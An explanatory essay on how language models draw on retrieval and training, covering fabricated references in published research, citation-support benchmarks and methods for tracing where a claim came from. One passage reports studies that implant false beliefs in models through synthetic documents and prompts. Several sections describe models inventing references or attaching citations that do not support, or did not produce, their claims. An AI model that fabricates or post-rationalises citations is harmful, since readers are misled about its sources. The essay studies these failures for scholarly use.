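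An and colleagues tested Llama 3 on 58 questions from quizzes for new engineers. It answered an average of 21.2 correctly without documents and 27 with ordinary retrieval, though on one quiz of ten questions, retrieval lowered its score from 3.6 to 2. The total rose to 38 when the researchers had the model pick out the jargon in each question and look it up in a glossary before searching. Historians could do the same with obsolete place names, old disease terms or the abbreviations of a particular office, if someone has compiled a glossary of them.

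Even a good search can leave the model short of evidence. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several reasons: the software may have split the evidence between passages, the highest-ranking results may not cover everything relevant, and a model with many passages in its context may miss or misread the important one. In the bridge example, a system could find three good articles about the accident that don't name the governor. A model with good general knowledge might then supply the name from its weights.

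### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

A retrieved passage may also contradict what the model learned in training. When Lewis and colleagues swapped one copy of Wikipedia for another, their system's answers generally followed the copy in use. But the facts in the text were plausible, and models behave differently when a claim is implausible.

Slocum and colleagues tested prompting as well as training. They had Claude write 20 prompts to make each false fact as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective one. The prompted model generally used the fact in practical tasks unless it was obviously absurd. When challenged, it often dropped the fact, whereas the model trained on synthetic documents usually kept asserting it.

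Sutradhar and Roger examined how a model handles a false statement in its prompt. The original version of Qwen3 8B often used the statement but almost always named the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it used the false fact without mentioning the prompt only 9% of the time. They also used a tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into the words it is closest to producing. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared far more often in the tool's output when the prompt contained a false fact than when it did not.

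They regard it as a failure when the model attributes the fact to the prompt, because they want to build models that act as if the fact were true. A scholar would usually prefer the attribution, because an answer that separates what a passage states from what the model would otherwise have produced is easier to check than one that merges the two.

These experiments used deliberate falsehoods, so models were usually right to abandon them under pressure. It isn't clear whether a model would defend a passage that is surprising but true. Historians also often want a false claim reported faithfully. If a physician in 1850 blamed cholera on bad air, a summary of his views should say that he did. A model that drifts towards the modern explanation would misstate his views, even though that explanation is more accurate.

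### Combining training with retrieval

Scholars can combine these methods, but early results were discouraging. In Ovadia and colleagues' test on current events, all three models did worse with both fine-tuning and retrieval than with retrieval alone. Lakatos and colleagues also warn that adding retrieval to a fine-tuned model can lower its performance. One likely reason is that training on raw articles gives a model no practice in answering from a passage, and may weaken its ability to do so.

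Later results from combining fine-tuning with retrieval are better when the training suits the task. Han and colleagues gave retrieved passages to models they had trained on mixed synthetic text, and accuracy was on average 9.1% higher than when they used retrieval with the original models. The training set included questions with explained answers, which may have preserved the models' ability to answer questions. The older finding therefore seems to apply to a particular kind of fine-tuning rather than to combining the methods in general.

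Fine-tuning can also teach a model to use retrieval. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, describes Self-RAG, which fine-tunes a model to decide when to search and to assess both the passages it retrieves and its own answer. The survey reports clear advantages in checking facts and writing long texts. This approach is attractive for scholars because the archive stays outside the model and training only has to teach the skill of using it. Training can't fix a search that finds nothing relevant, although a well-trained model might recognise that the search has failed.

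It is unclear how far these results apply to the best current models, because Yang and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues, and Han and colleagues all trained models with 14 billion weights or fewer. Larger models seem to learn better from synthetic text. Han and colleagues estimate that, to match retrieval, a model with 14 billion weights needs 102 times as much generated text as the original documents contained, while one with 1.7 billion needs 813 times as much. For an archive of 10 million tokens, the larger model would still need about a billion generated tokens, and someone would have to check at least a sample of them against the sources.

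## Whether the references are real and support the claim

The tests of retrieval and fine-tuning counted correct answers. Scholars also need good references, and a correct answer can come with a bad one. Readers can check whether a source exists and supports the claim without knowing anything about the model. Software can often confirm that a source exists, but it is far less reliable at judging whether the source supports the claim. In tools that search before they answer, unsupported claims are now much more common than invented sources.

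### Why a model working from memory invents references

References have a fixed form, and a model's training text contains millions of them. Without search, the model generates a reference token by token, like any other text. After one surname, it gives a high probability to others from the same field, then to a likely year, a title made of the field's usual words, and a journal that publishes on the subject. The training text repeats a famous paper's reference so often that the correct continuation is by far the most probable. If a paper appeared in only a few reference lists, the correct continuation is less likely, and the model may join its author to someone else's title. Kalai and colleagues described the same difficulty with birthdays that appear only once in the training data.

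Small chances of error also add up. Suppose a reference has six parts (authors, title, journal, year, volume and page) and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If these chances were independent, the whole reference would be right only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). In practice they are not independent, because a model that produces the right title is also more likely to produce the right journal.

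Invented references look convincing because their parts are often real. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found that the fabricated references in surveys of language-model research recombined genuine bibliographic details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and the correct venue but entirely the wrong authors. The listed authors were all prominent in the field but had published nothing together that year.

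*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) measured how often models invent references. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi turned off search in GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, and asked each model for ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care. Two specialists looked up all 300 references and found that 85 did not exist and another 80 contained errors, such as a wrong year or a misspelled name. DeepSeek invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok 50%. The rates also varied by topic. Grok invented none of its ten references on raised pressure in the skull, but nine of ten on brain monitoring.

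The prompt told the models not to fabricate references, but it also asked for exactly ten, so a model could not follow the instructions and list only the six or seven it was likely to get right. A scholar who asks for "any references you are sure of" might get better results. Newer models still invent references. *AI-assisted peer review* cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. The two studies used different subjects and prompts, so GPT-5.3's higher figure doesn't mean models have become worse.

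Seifi and Seyfi also looked at identifiers, such as the DOI, a permanent code that leads to a publication's web page. Of the fabricated references, 54% had no identifier, compared with 14% of the fully accurate ones. A missing identifier is therefore a reason for suspicion, but a working one doesn't prove that a reference is real, because three of the fabricated references had one.

### Two audits with very different totals

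Two audits from May 2026 measured how many fabricated references get past authors, reviewers and editors. Each covered about 2.5 million papers, but one counted 4,046 fabricated references over three years and the other estimated 146,932 for 2025 alone.

The larger figure comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026). They collected 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers that journals have often not yet reviewed, and from PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical papers. They searched for each title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic material and correct badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% without a match. Finally, they searched for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

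A reference still unmatched at this point may be real. It may cite an obscure book, and unmatched references existed long before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the unmatched rate from before language models became common as a baseline and counted only the increase above it. If 10 references in 1,000 had no match in 2021 and 14 in 1,000 had none in 2025, this method would attribute 4 in 1,000 to language models but would not identify which ones.

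By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. That came to about 12,700 references in one month. Zhao and colleagues assumed the trends would continue to the end of the year, which gave them the total of 146,932.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues instead tried to identify each fabricated reference, and reported their results in a letter in *The Lancet*. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two methods. Topaz's team started with 125.6 million references in PubMed Central's open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026, and kept the 97.1 million that had a DOI or PubMed number. Software compared each reference with the record its identifier led to. If the two did not match, the software searched several databases for the cited title, and a language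 model helped rule out mismatches caused by formatting.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports on an analysis that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In that analysis, the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

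### Why the totals differ

Zhao and colleagues covered more collections, which explains only part of the gap. For PubMed Central alone, they estimated 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years of open-access papers from the same collection. The monthly figure appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample of PubMed Central papers that Zhao's team examined, which adds some uncertainty.

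Topaz's team excluded references without an identifier, which probably matters more. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, 46 of the 85 fabricated references had none, so the audit would have skipped them unless a publisher had added an identifier later. Practical Neurology notes that the team tested how many of the references it flagged were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones it had missed. The team's total is best read as a minimum.

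Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 146,932 could be too high or too low. It would be too high if references to works missing from the databases had become more common since 2022 for some other reason, because the baseline removes only errors that already existed. It would be too low if many fabrications combine a real title with the wrong authors, since the method checks only titles. The method also accepts a title as real when Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so a fake title can pass once several papers have copied it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them. The true number is probably well above Topaz's count, but the exact figure is uncertain.

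Smaller studies show that a faulty detector can exaggerate the problem. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys were phantoms. Extracting the reference lists again from the source files reduced the figure to about 0.14%. In *Testing Our Foundations*, software flagged 464 references as suspicious, but manual checking confirmed only 30, in 14 papers. Zhao and colleagues' baseline accounts for errors like these as long as the error rate stays constant.

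Both audits found that fabricated references are spread thinly across many papers. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, although one paper had fabricated 18 of its 30 references. Reviewers seldom notice them. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes 100 fabricated references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, after three to five reviewers had read each paper. Its data come from GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI text.

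Retraction Watch reports that two former editors of medical journals want all papers with fabricated references retracted, while Topaz and the research-integrity scholar David Resnik think retraction should depend on how much the paper relies on the fabricated source. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that a fabricated citation can amount to misconduct when citations serve as a paper's data. A fabricated source does more damage to a literature review than to a chemistry paper that cites it in passing.

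### What the audits leave open about method

Neither audit can show which tool or steering method produced a fabricated reference, because both start from what appeared in print. A chatbot may have generated the reference from memory. A retrieval system may have found a real paper whose details the model then garbled, which *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns can happen even when a model has direct access to a scholarly database. Or a person may have made the reference up. Topaz's team could not determine the cause and mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) among the possibilities.

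Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, and a correlation of 0.441 between AI use and fabricated references across arXiv subfields. These findings support their view that language models are a major cause, but don't distinguish the effects of prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning. An audit of published papers also can't give an error rate for any method, because nobody knows how many bad references authors removed before publication. Researchers have to test the tools directly to measure error rates.

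### When does a source support a claim?

In *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) call a correct answer grounded if it cites relevant documents that support its main factual claims, misgrounded if the cited source does not support the claim, and ungrounded if there is no citation. In their example, the true statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, and misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. They count both false and misgrounded answers as hallucinations.

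Studies of longer answers often use two measures, citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of statements needing a source whose citations support them. Precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to and add something to it. Suppose an answer has ten statements that need a source, and the citations support eight of them. It has 12 citations, of which nine are useful. Recall is 0.8 and precision is 0.75. The two are often combined into a single score, F1:

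F1 = 2 × (0.8 × 0.75) / (0.8 + 0.75) = 0.77

A system can score well on both measures by finding a suitable source after it has written the answer, so neither shows whether the model used the source to write it.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Legal research companies had promised that retrieval would solve the problem. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval.

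They assembled 202 questions, writing or adapting 162 and taking the other 40 word for word from existing collections. They registered the full set publicly before the tests so that they could not choose questions the tools were known to fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 had answers that depended on the court or the date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption that the tool should have corrected. Legal experts scored every answer by hand. Another scorer independently labelled 48 of the answers, and the labels agreed 85% of the time.

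The three tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% accurately. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and had the highest hallucination rate. Ask Practical Law AI was accurate on only about 20%, mostly because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4, so retrieval helped, but far less than the advertising suggested.

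These rates are for whole answers, and a single error made an answer count as a hallucination. If each statement had a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with nine statements would contain an error 17% of the time, and one with 20 statements 33% of the time. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, which, as Magesh and colleagues point out, may account for some of the difference between their rates. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the tests, so the figures are for particular products in 2024 and are not a guide to current ones.

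### A real case cited for the opposite of its ruling

Lexis's promise was true in a narrow sense, since its citations linked to real documents. But when asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI cited a real case decided by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the search retrieved the case because it mentioned judges often and had a plaintiff named William Luther.

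An error is harder to notice when the source is real and relevant. Westlaw's tool, for example, cited *Robers v. United States* (2014) for the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided. The case concerned mortgages obtained by fraud. A court that orders the fraudster to repay the bank must deduct any of the bank's property that has been returned. The tool said that taking the house after the borrower stops paying counts as returning property. The Court ruled that it does not, because the property the bank lost was money, and receiving the house did not return any of it.

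The cited opinion contradicts the answer, but only someone who read it would find that out. The citation would pass almost any automatic check because the case exists, the details are correct, and the case is about fraudulent loans and collateral. The opinion also discusses the same phrase from the law that the answer relies on.

Magesh and colleagues found other errors of this kind. Westlaw's tool presented a company's announcement about its own policy as the view of the court that described it. Lexis+ AI explained a rule from an earlier case as if it were still in force, and cited the decision that had overturned it.

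Historians should expect similar mistakes, because their sources often set out views that the authors reject. A pamphlet against quarantine might spend two pages summarising the case for it. If a retrieval system copies only those pages into the context, the model may cite the pamphlet as support for quarantine. The quotation and page number would be correct, but the rest of the pamphlet would show that its author opposed quarantine.

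### Retrieval compared with memory in OpenScholar

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest comparison of references with and without retrieval. The system searches 45 million open-access papers, split into passages of 250 words. After the usual search and reranking, a language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft, searches again if something is missing, and checks whether the passages support the statements that need a source.

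Asai and colleagues gave the same research questions to models without search and required them to list the titles of the papers they relied on. The table shows the share of the listed papers that did not exist.

| System | Computer science | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, from memory | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 78.7% | 94.8% |
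| OpenScholar with a model of 8 billion weights | 0% | 0% |

OpenScholar had no invented references because its model cites by generating a number that points to a retrieved passage, so every citation leads to a paper in the collection or in the search results. Any system that builds its references this way can avoid invented ones, whichever language model it uses. The models without search did much worse in this test than those in Seifi and Seyfi's, perhaps because they were older and had to answer specialised research questions as well as supply references.

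References also supported the claims better, but support remained a problem. The next table shows scores on 100 computer science questions. Correctness measures how well an answer met criteria based largely on experts' lists of what it should contain. Citation F1 runs from 0 to 100.

| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from memory | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval | 52.4 | 31.1 |
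| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| OpenScholar with its own 8-billion-weight model | 51.1 | 47.9 |

GPT-4o's answers from memory were only a little less correct than those with ordinary retrieval, but few of its references existed, and even those seldom supported the text. OpenScholar's small model had the best citations. Asai and colleagues had fine-tuned it on examples of well-cited answers, which gives some support for combining the methods. The citation scores may be somewhat too low because the test treats each sentence separately and can miss a citation in the next one.

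Search quality had a large effect. When Asai and colleagues removed the reranking step from the GPT-4o version, its citation score fell from 39.5 to 22.9. When they removed only the final check for support, it fell to 30.6.

Scientists preferred answers from the GPT-4o version to ones written by experts 70% of the time, and answers from the 8-billion-weight version 51% of the time. These preferences are weak evidence about the references, because people may prefer an answer without checking its sources. In a sample of 59 explanations for these choices, only 9% mentioned citations, while 29% mentioned how much the answer covered.

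### Research agents in 2026

Since then, research agents, which companies often call "deep research", have become common. They run many searches and produce a long report with links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the links were real. If a link didn't open, they looked for an old copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and counted the link as invented if there was none.

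By this standard, between 3% and 13% of the addresses given by ten models and agents had never existed. The true share may be lower, since the archive does not hold every real page. A separate test of three models in 32 fields counted links that failed to open for any reason. The share ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and classical studies was also among the worst fields. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025. The problem is easy to fix, since the share of failed links fell below 1% when Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links.

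References that don't support the claim are much harder to fix. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) used 14 models as research agents, with questions drawn from a set of 130. They checked whether each link in the agents' reports opened, whether the page was on the same subject as the claim, and whether it supported the claim. A language model made the last two judgements. The table shows some of the results.

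| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

More than half of GPT-5.4's claims were not supported by the pages they linked to. A reader who clicked a few of the links would still find that they all worked and that nearly all led to suitable pages, so even a careful spot check of links and titles would make the references seem more reliable than they are.

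When models searched more, their sources supported fewer of their cited claims. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two searches or other tool calls, the sources supported 79% of its cited claims. That share fell to 46% with up to ten calls and 17% with up to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6 it fell less steeply, from 80% to 58%. Nearly all the links still opened and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues think the models lose track of which source contained which fact.

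Some of these scores are probably too low. When several sentences without links came before a link, the software counted the link as a citation for all of them, which may not have been the intention. It also counted a claim as unsupported if the judge was uncertain. The earlier estimate for medical journals was that about 25% of human authors' citations are inaccurate. Claude Opus 4.5 is close to that figure and the other models do worse, though the standards differ.

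### Where agents lose track of their sources

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three leading open-source research systems. In each system, some agents search and summarise, others turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone. They had a language model check sentences from each agent's output on 20 tasks against the material that the agent had received.

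Agents that summarised a single document were the most reliable. In MS-Agent, only 0.9% of their sentences contained a mistake. In Nvidia's AI-Q, where one agent summarised all the documents from a search together, 62% of the summarising agent's sentences did. Agents that wrote notes made mistakes in 47% to 71% of sentences. Longer searches put more material through summarising and note-writing, which helps explain why they lead to worse citations.

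Many of the errors were lost or incomplete citations rather than false statements. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report arose at the orchestrator. About 31% of these were statements that the orchestrator's material did not fully support. In the rest, the material supported the statement, but the orchestrator had left out a citation or relied on notes that had none. A claim that the cited page does not support may therefore be supported by another document that the system found, but the reader still has to find that document.

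Hirsch and colleagues instructed the orchestrator not to use uncited information and replaced the notes with passages copied directly from the sources. Citation recall rose by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7. These modest gains suggest that a historian will get better citations by asking about a few documents at a time and keeping the original passages in the context. HistoRAG is consistent with this approach, since the historian selects passages before the model generates any text.

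The language model that judged the sentences chose the same label as human readers on 76% of a sample of 50, so the study's individual percentages are rough. The difference between 0.9% and 62% is still far too large to be the result of labeling errors.

### What software can check and what takes reading

Badalova and Mayr tested five free programs that look for fabricated or faulty references. They used three documents with 104 references and had confirmed by hand that 33 of these had problems.

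| Program | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker, the best program, missed only one faulty reference, but it also flagged half of the sound ones. These false alarms matter more in ordinary use, where faulty references are much rarer than in the test. Suppose an editor checks 1,000 references, of which four are fabricated, roughly the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv. At the rates in the test, RefChecker would catch all four but also flag about 505 real references, so fewer than one warning in a hundred would be correct. The false alarms had causes such as missing database entries and badly extracted text, so a cleanly formatted list of recent articles should produce fewer, and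 a historian's list of archives, old pamphlets and books in several languages should produce more.

The next table sets out which errors a program can find and where a person still has to read.

| Error | Automatic check | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody published the cited work | Database search finds most cases, but flags real works that the database lacks | Look in library catalogues and on the publisher's site |
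| The title is real but the authors or year are wrong | Comparison of every detail with the database record; a search by title alone misses it | Compare the reference with the title page |
| The web address never existed | Opening the link and looking for an archived copy | Find out whether the page has moved |
| The source is about something else | A language model usually notices | Read the abstract or introduction |
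| The source is relevant but does not support the claim | A language model can flag doubtful cases, with many errors | Read the passage and the text around it |
| Later work has overturned the source | Some databases mark retracted papers and overruled cases | Search the later literature |

Zhao and colleagues think that citing a real source for something it does not contain is a more common problem than citing an invented one, and harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies AI ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch something similar, calling fabricated references the "tip of the iceberg".

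Reading a sample of citations can help a scholar choose between tools, but a small sample can miss a high failure rate. If 14% of a tool's citations lacked support, a random sample of 20 would still contain no bad ones about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The scholar therefore still needs to read the source behind every citation she uses before she publishes.

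## Whether the origin of a claim can be traced

A model can cite a page that fully supports a claim without having taken the claim from that page. Advocates of retrieval such as Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann hold that retrieval keeps a statement connected to its source, while fine-tuning cuts the connection. Experiments suggest this contrast is real but overstated. Retrieval records which passages were in the context, but the model may have used only some of them, or none. Training hides the origin of most claims, though researchers with the training texts can partly recover it.

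### The removal test

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and the search finds a passage that gives it as Berlin. The answer will look the same whether the model used the passage or relied on its weights. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* to define a faithful citation. The passage must be in the model's context, support the statement, and have had a causal effect on it. If the model produces the answer from its weights and then attaches a passage that agrees, they call the citation post-rationalised.

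The obvious way to test for a causal effect is to take the passage away. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) writes this as a difference between two probabilities:

effect of a passage = p(claim | context with the passage) − p(claim | context without it)

Suppose a historian asks a model for the date of a famous treaty. The model gives the correct date a probability of 0.92 with the cited passage in its context and 0.90 without it. The passage barely changes the probability, so by this test it did not produce the claim. The historian then asks when an obscure physician left Hamburg. The correct date again has a probability of 0.92 with the cited passage, but only 0.05 without it, so the passage added 0.87. Only the citation for the physician is faithful, although a reader would find each date in its cited passage.

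The test can miss passages that repeat each other. If two passages both give the physician's date, removing either one might leave the probability at 0.91, so neither would seem to matter, even though removing both cuts it to 0.05. The test also can't show whether the model used a passage it didn't need. A model that could have produced the treaty's date unaided may still have taken it from the passage.

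### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, deal with repetition by removing random combinations of sentences. They distinguish between sources that support a statement and sources that led the model to generate it, and their tool looks for the ones that led to it. It splits the context into sentences, removes a random selection, computes the probability of the original statement, and repeats this many times. In one example, 32 rounds were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because most statements depend on only a few. The tool then fits an equation to the results:

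ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the statement, and v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is in the context and 0 otherwise. The weight w₁ is that sentence's score, and b is the value of the left-hand side when every sentence is removed. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which, unlike a probability, has no upper or lower limit. If each passage in the historian's examples were a single sentence, alone in the context, the treaty passage would score 0.25 and the Hamburg passage 5.39. Two sentences that repeat each other both get positive scores, because about half the rounds include only one of them.

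ContextCite is especially useful when a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement as a result. A search for text that supports the statement finds nothing, but ContextCite can point to the sentence the model misread.

### Moving a citation by planting words

Wallat and colleagues tested whether models choose citations for shallow reasons. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to give answers with citations, and real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. For each question, they gave the model five passages and recorded which ones it cited. They then took a short piece of a cited statement, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. The added words did not make that passage evidence for the statement. They then asked the question again.

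When they planted the words in a random passage, the model cited it for the statement in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. The comparison required the new answers to repeat the original statement, and between 63% and 70% of them did.

In Wallat and colleagues' experiment, one model cited a deliberately altered passage 57% of the time under the condition, out of three, that most encouraged it to do so. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports this figure, the highest in the experiment, as the share of citations in current systems that are post-rationalised. Wallat and colleagues' own summary can be read that way, but the experiment doesn't support that claim.

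Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, they asked who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*, and the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the context.

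The citation moved in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions about other web pages. In the control, which left out the planted words, it never moved, because the context was identical to the original. The control mattered more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Counting any citation of the altered passage gave rates of 79% to 90%, but the control rate was 100%, since these passages were in the test only because the model had cited them. Counting only citations for the claim in question gave rates of 11% to 20%.

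Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built by training the same model further, with rewards for correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since an agent that attached the wrong citation to a right answer still received the full reward.

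These experiments are weaker evidence about where the answers came from. The model may well have taken Ledger's name from the right article and attached the wrong number to it. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model told to answer only from the passages arguably followed its instructions.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, investigated what inside Llama-3.1-8B determines whether it adds a citation. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a relevant passage and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of starting a citation rather than ending the sentence. The choice depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the passage. Changing the values at the word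 "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The values at the answer itself, where a faithful citation should originate, were not among those that affected the choice most.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model can choose its citations through a process that runs in parallel with the one that produces the answer. They studied one fairly small model and fixed-form questions, but their conclusion fits the way the Ledger citation moved while the answer did not change.

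### Changing a fact in the passages

A better way to trace an answer's origin is to change the facts in the passages. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, picked a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the new answer contained the false number, the model had used the passages, and if it contained the original number, the model had relied on its weights.

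Qwen2.5-7B was given altered passages and asked when the first iPhone came out. It repeated the false date in them, 29 June 1967. When asked when the Seljuk Empire began, it gave the correct date, 1037, but cited two passages that had been altered to read 1866.

Across six open models with up to 14 billion weights, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from memory. The rate depended on how far the date had been moved.

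| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting an impossible date is good judgement, so the top row is probably the best guide to ordinary use. The rates were about twice as high in an early version of the study, because Abbas and colleagues had altered the text of the passages but not the titles. The true year was still available to the model in titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Other experiments that swap facts may have the same flaw.

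Larger models in the same family relied on memory more often, though no one has run this test on the largest current models. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, gave the false number with a warning that the source seemed to be wrong, and scholars would welcome such warnings.

The presence of a citation did not show whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. The four largest models gave citations for 89% to 100% of claims from memory, about the same as for claims taken from the passages. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model choosing a passage that agrees with what it has already generated. That can't be the whole explanation, because in their test the cited passage contradicted the claim, and a competent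 checker should have detected the contradiction. Their argument is stronger for ordinary use. If the passages are unaltered and the model remembers correctly, the claim and the passage agree, so even a perfect check for support could not show that the claim came from memory.

The study also tested methods that measure how much each passage contributed. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, ContextCite picked out the claim from memory 51% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. A method that compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number alone, with and without the passages, averaged 79%. But even in that method's best result, more than half of the claims it flagged as coming from memory had come from the passages.

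This method shares a weakness with the removal test, which is that a model can use a passage even when it already knows the fact. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but in 191 of those cases it still followed the altered passages. The removal test would have classed many of these citations as unfaithful because the model didn't need the passage. A small difference between the two probabilities is therefore a reason to suspect a citation, and the way to confirm the suspicion is to change the fact in the passage.

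### Influence functions

The removal test also applies to training, where the question is how likely the claim would be if a given text had been missing from the training data. Answering it directly would mean training the model again for every text. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the answer from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

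influence(text, claim) = g(claim)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(text)

The two g's are gradients, one for the claim and one for the text. A gradient is the list of slopes that a training step follows. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on the text also makes the claim more probable. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average loss over all the training data as the weights change. Its inverse reduces the effect of weights that cannot change much without raising the loss on the rest of the data.

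Suppose a model has only two weights, and the loss gradient is (2, 1) for the claim and (1, 3) for the text. Without H, the influence would be 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. If the loss curves four times as sharply for the first weight as for the second, the formula divides the first product by 4, so the influence is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. Dividing by the number of training texts gives the estimated rise in the claim's loss if this text were missing. With 1,000 texts, the rise is 0.0035. If the claim is a single token with a probability of 0.92, the probability would fall to about 0.917.

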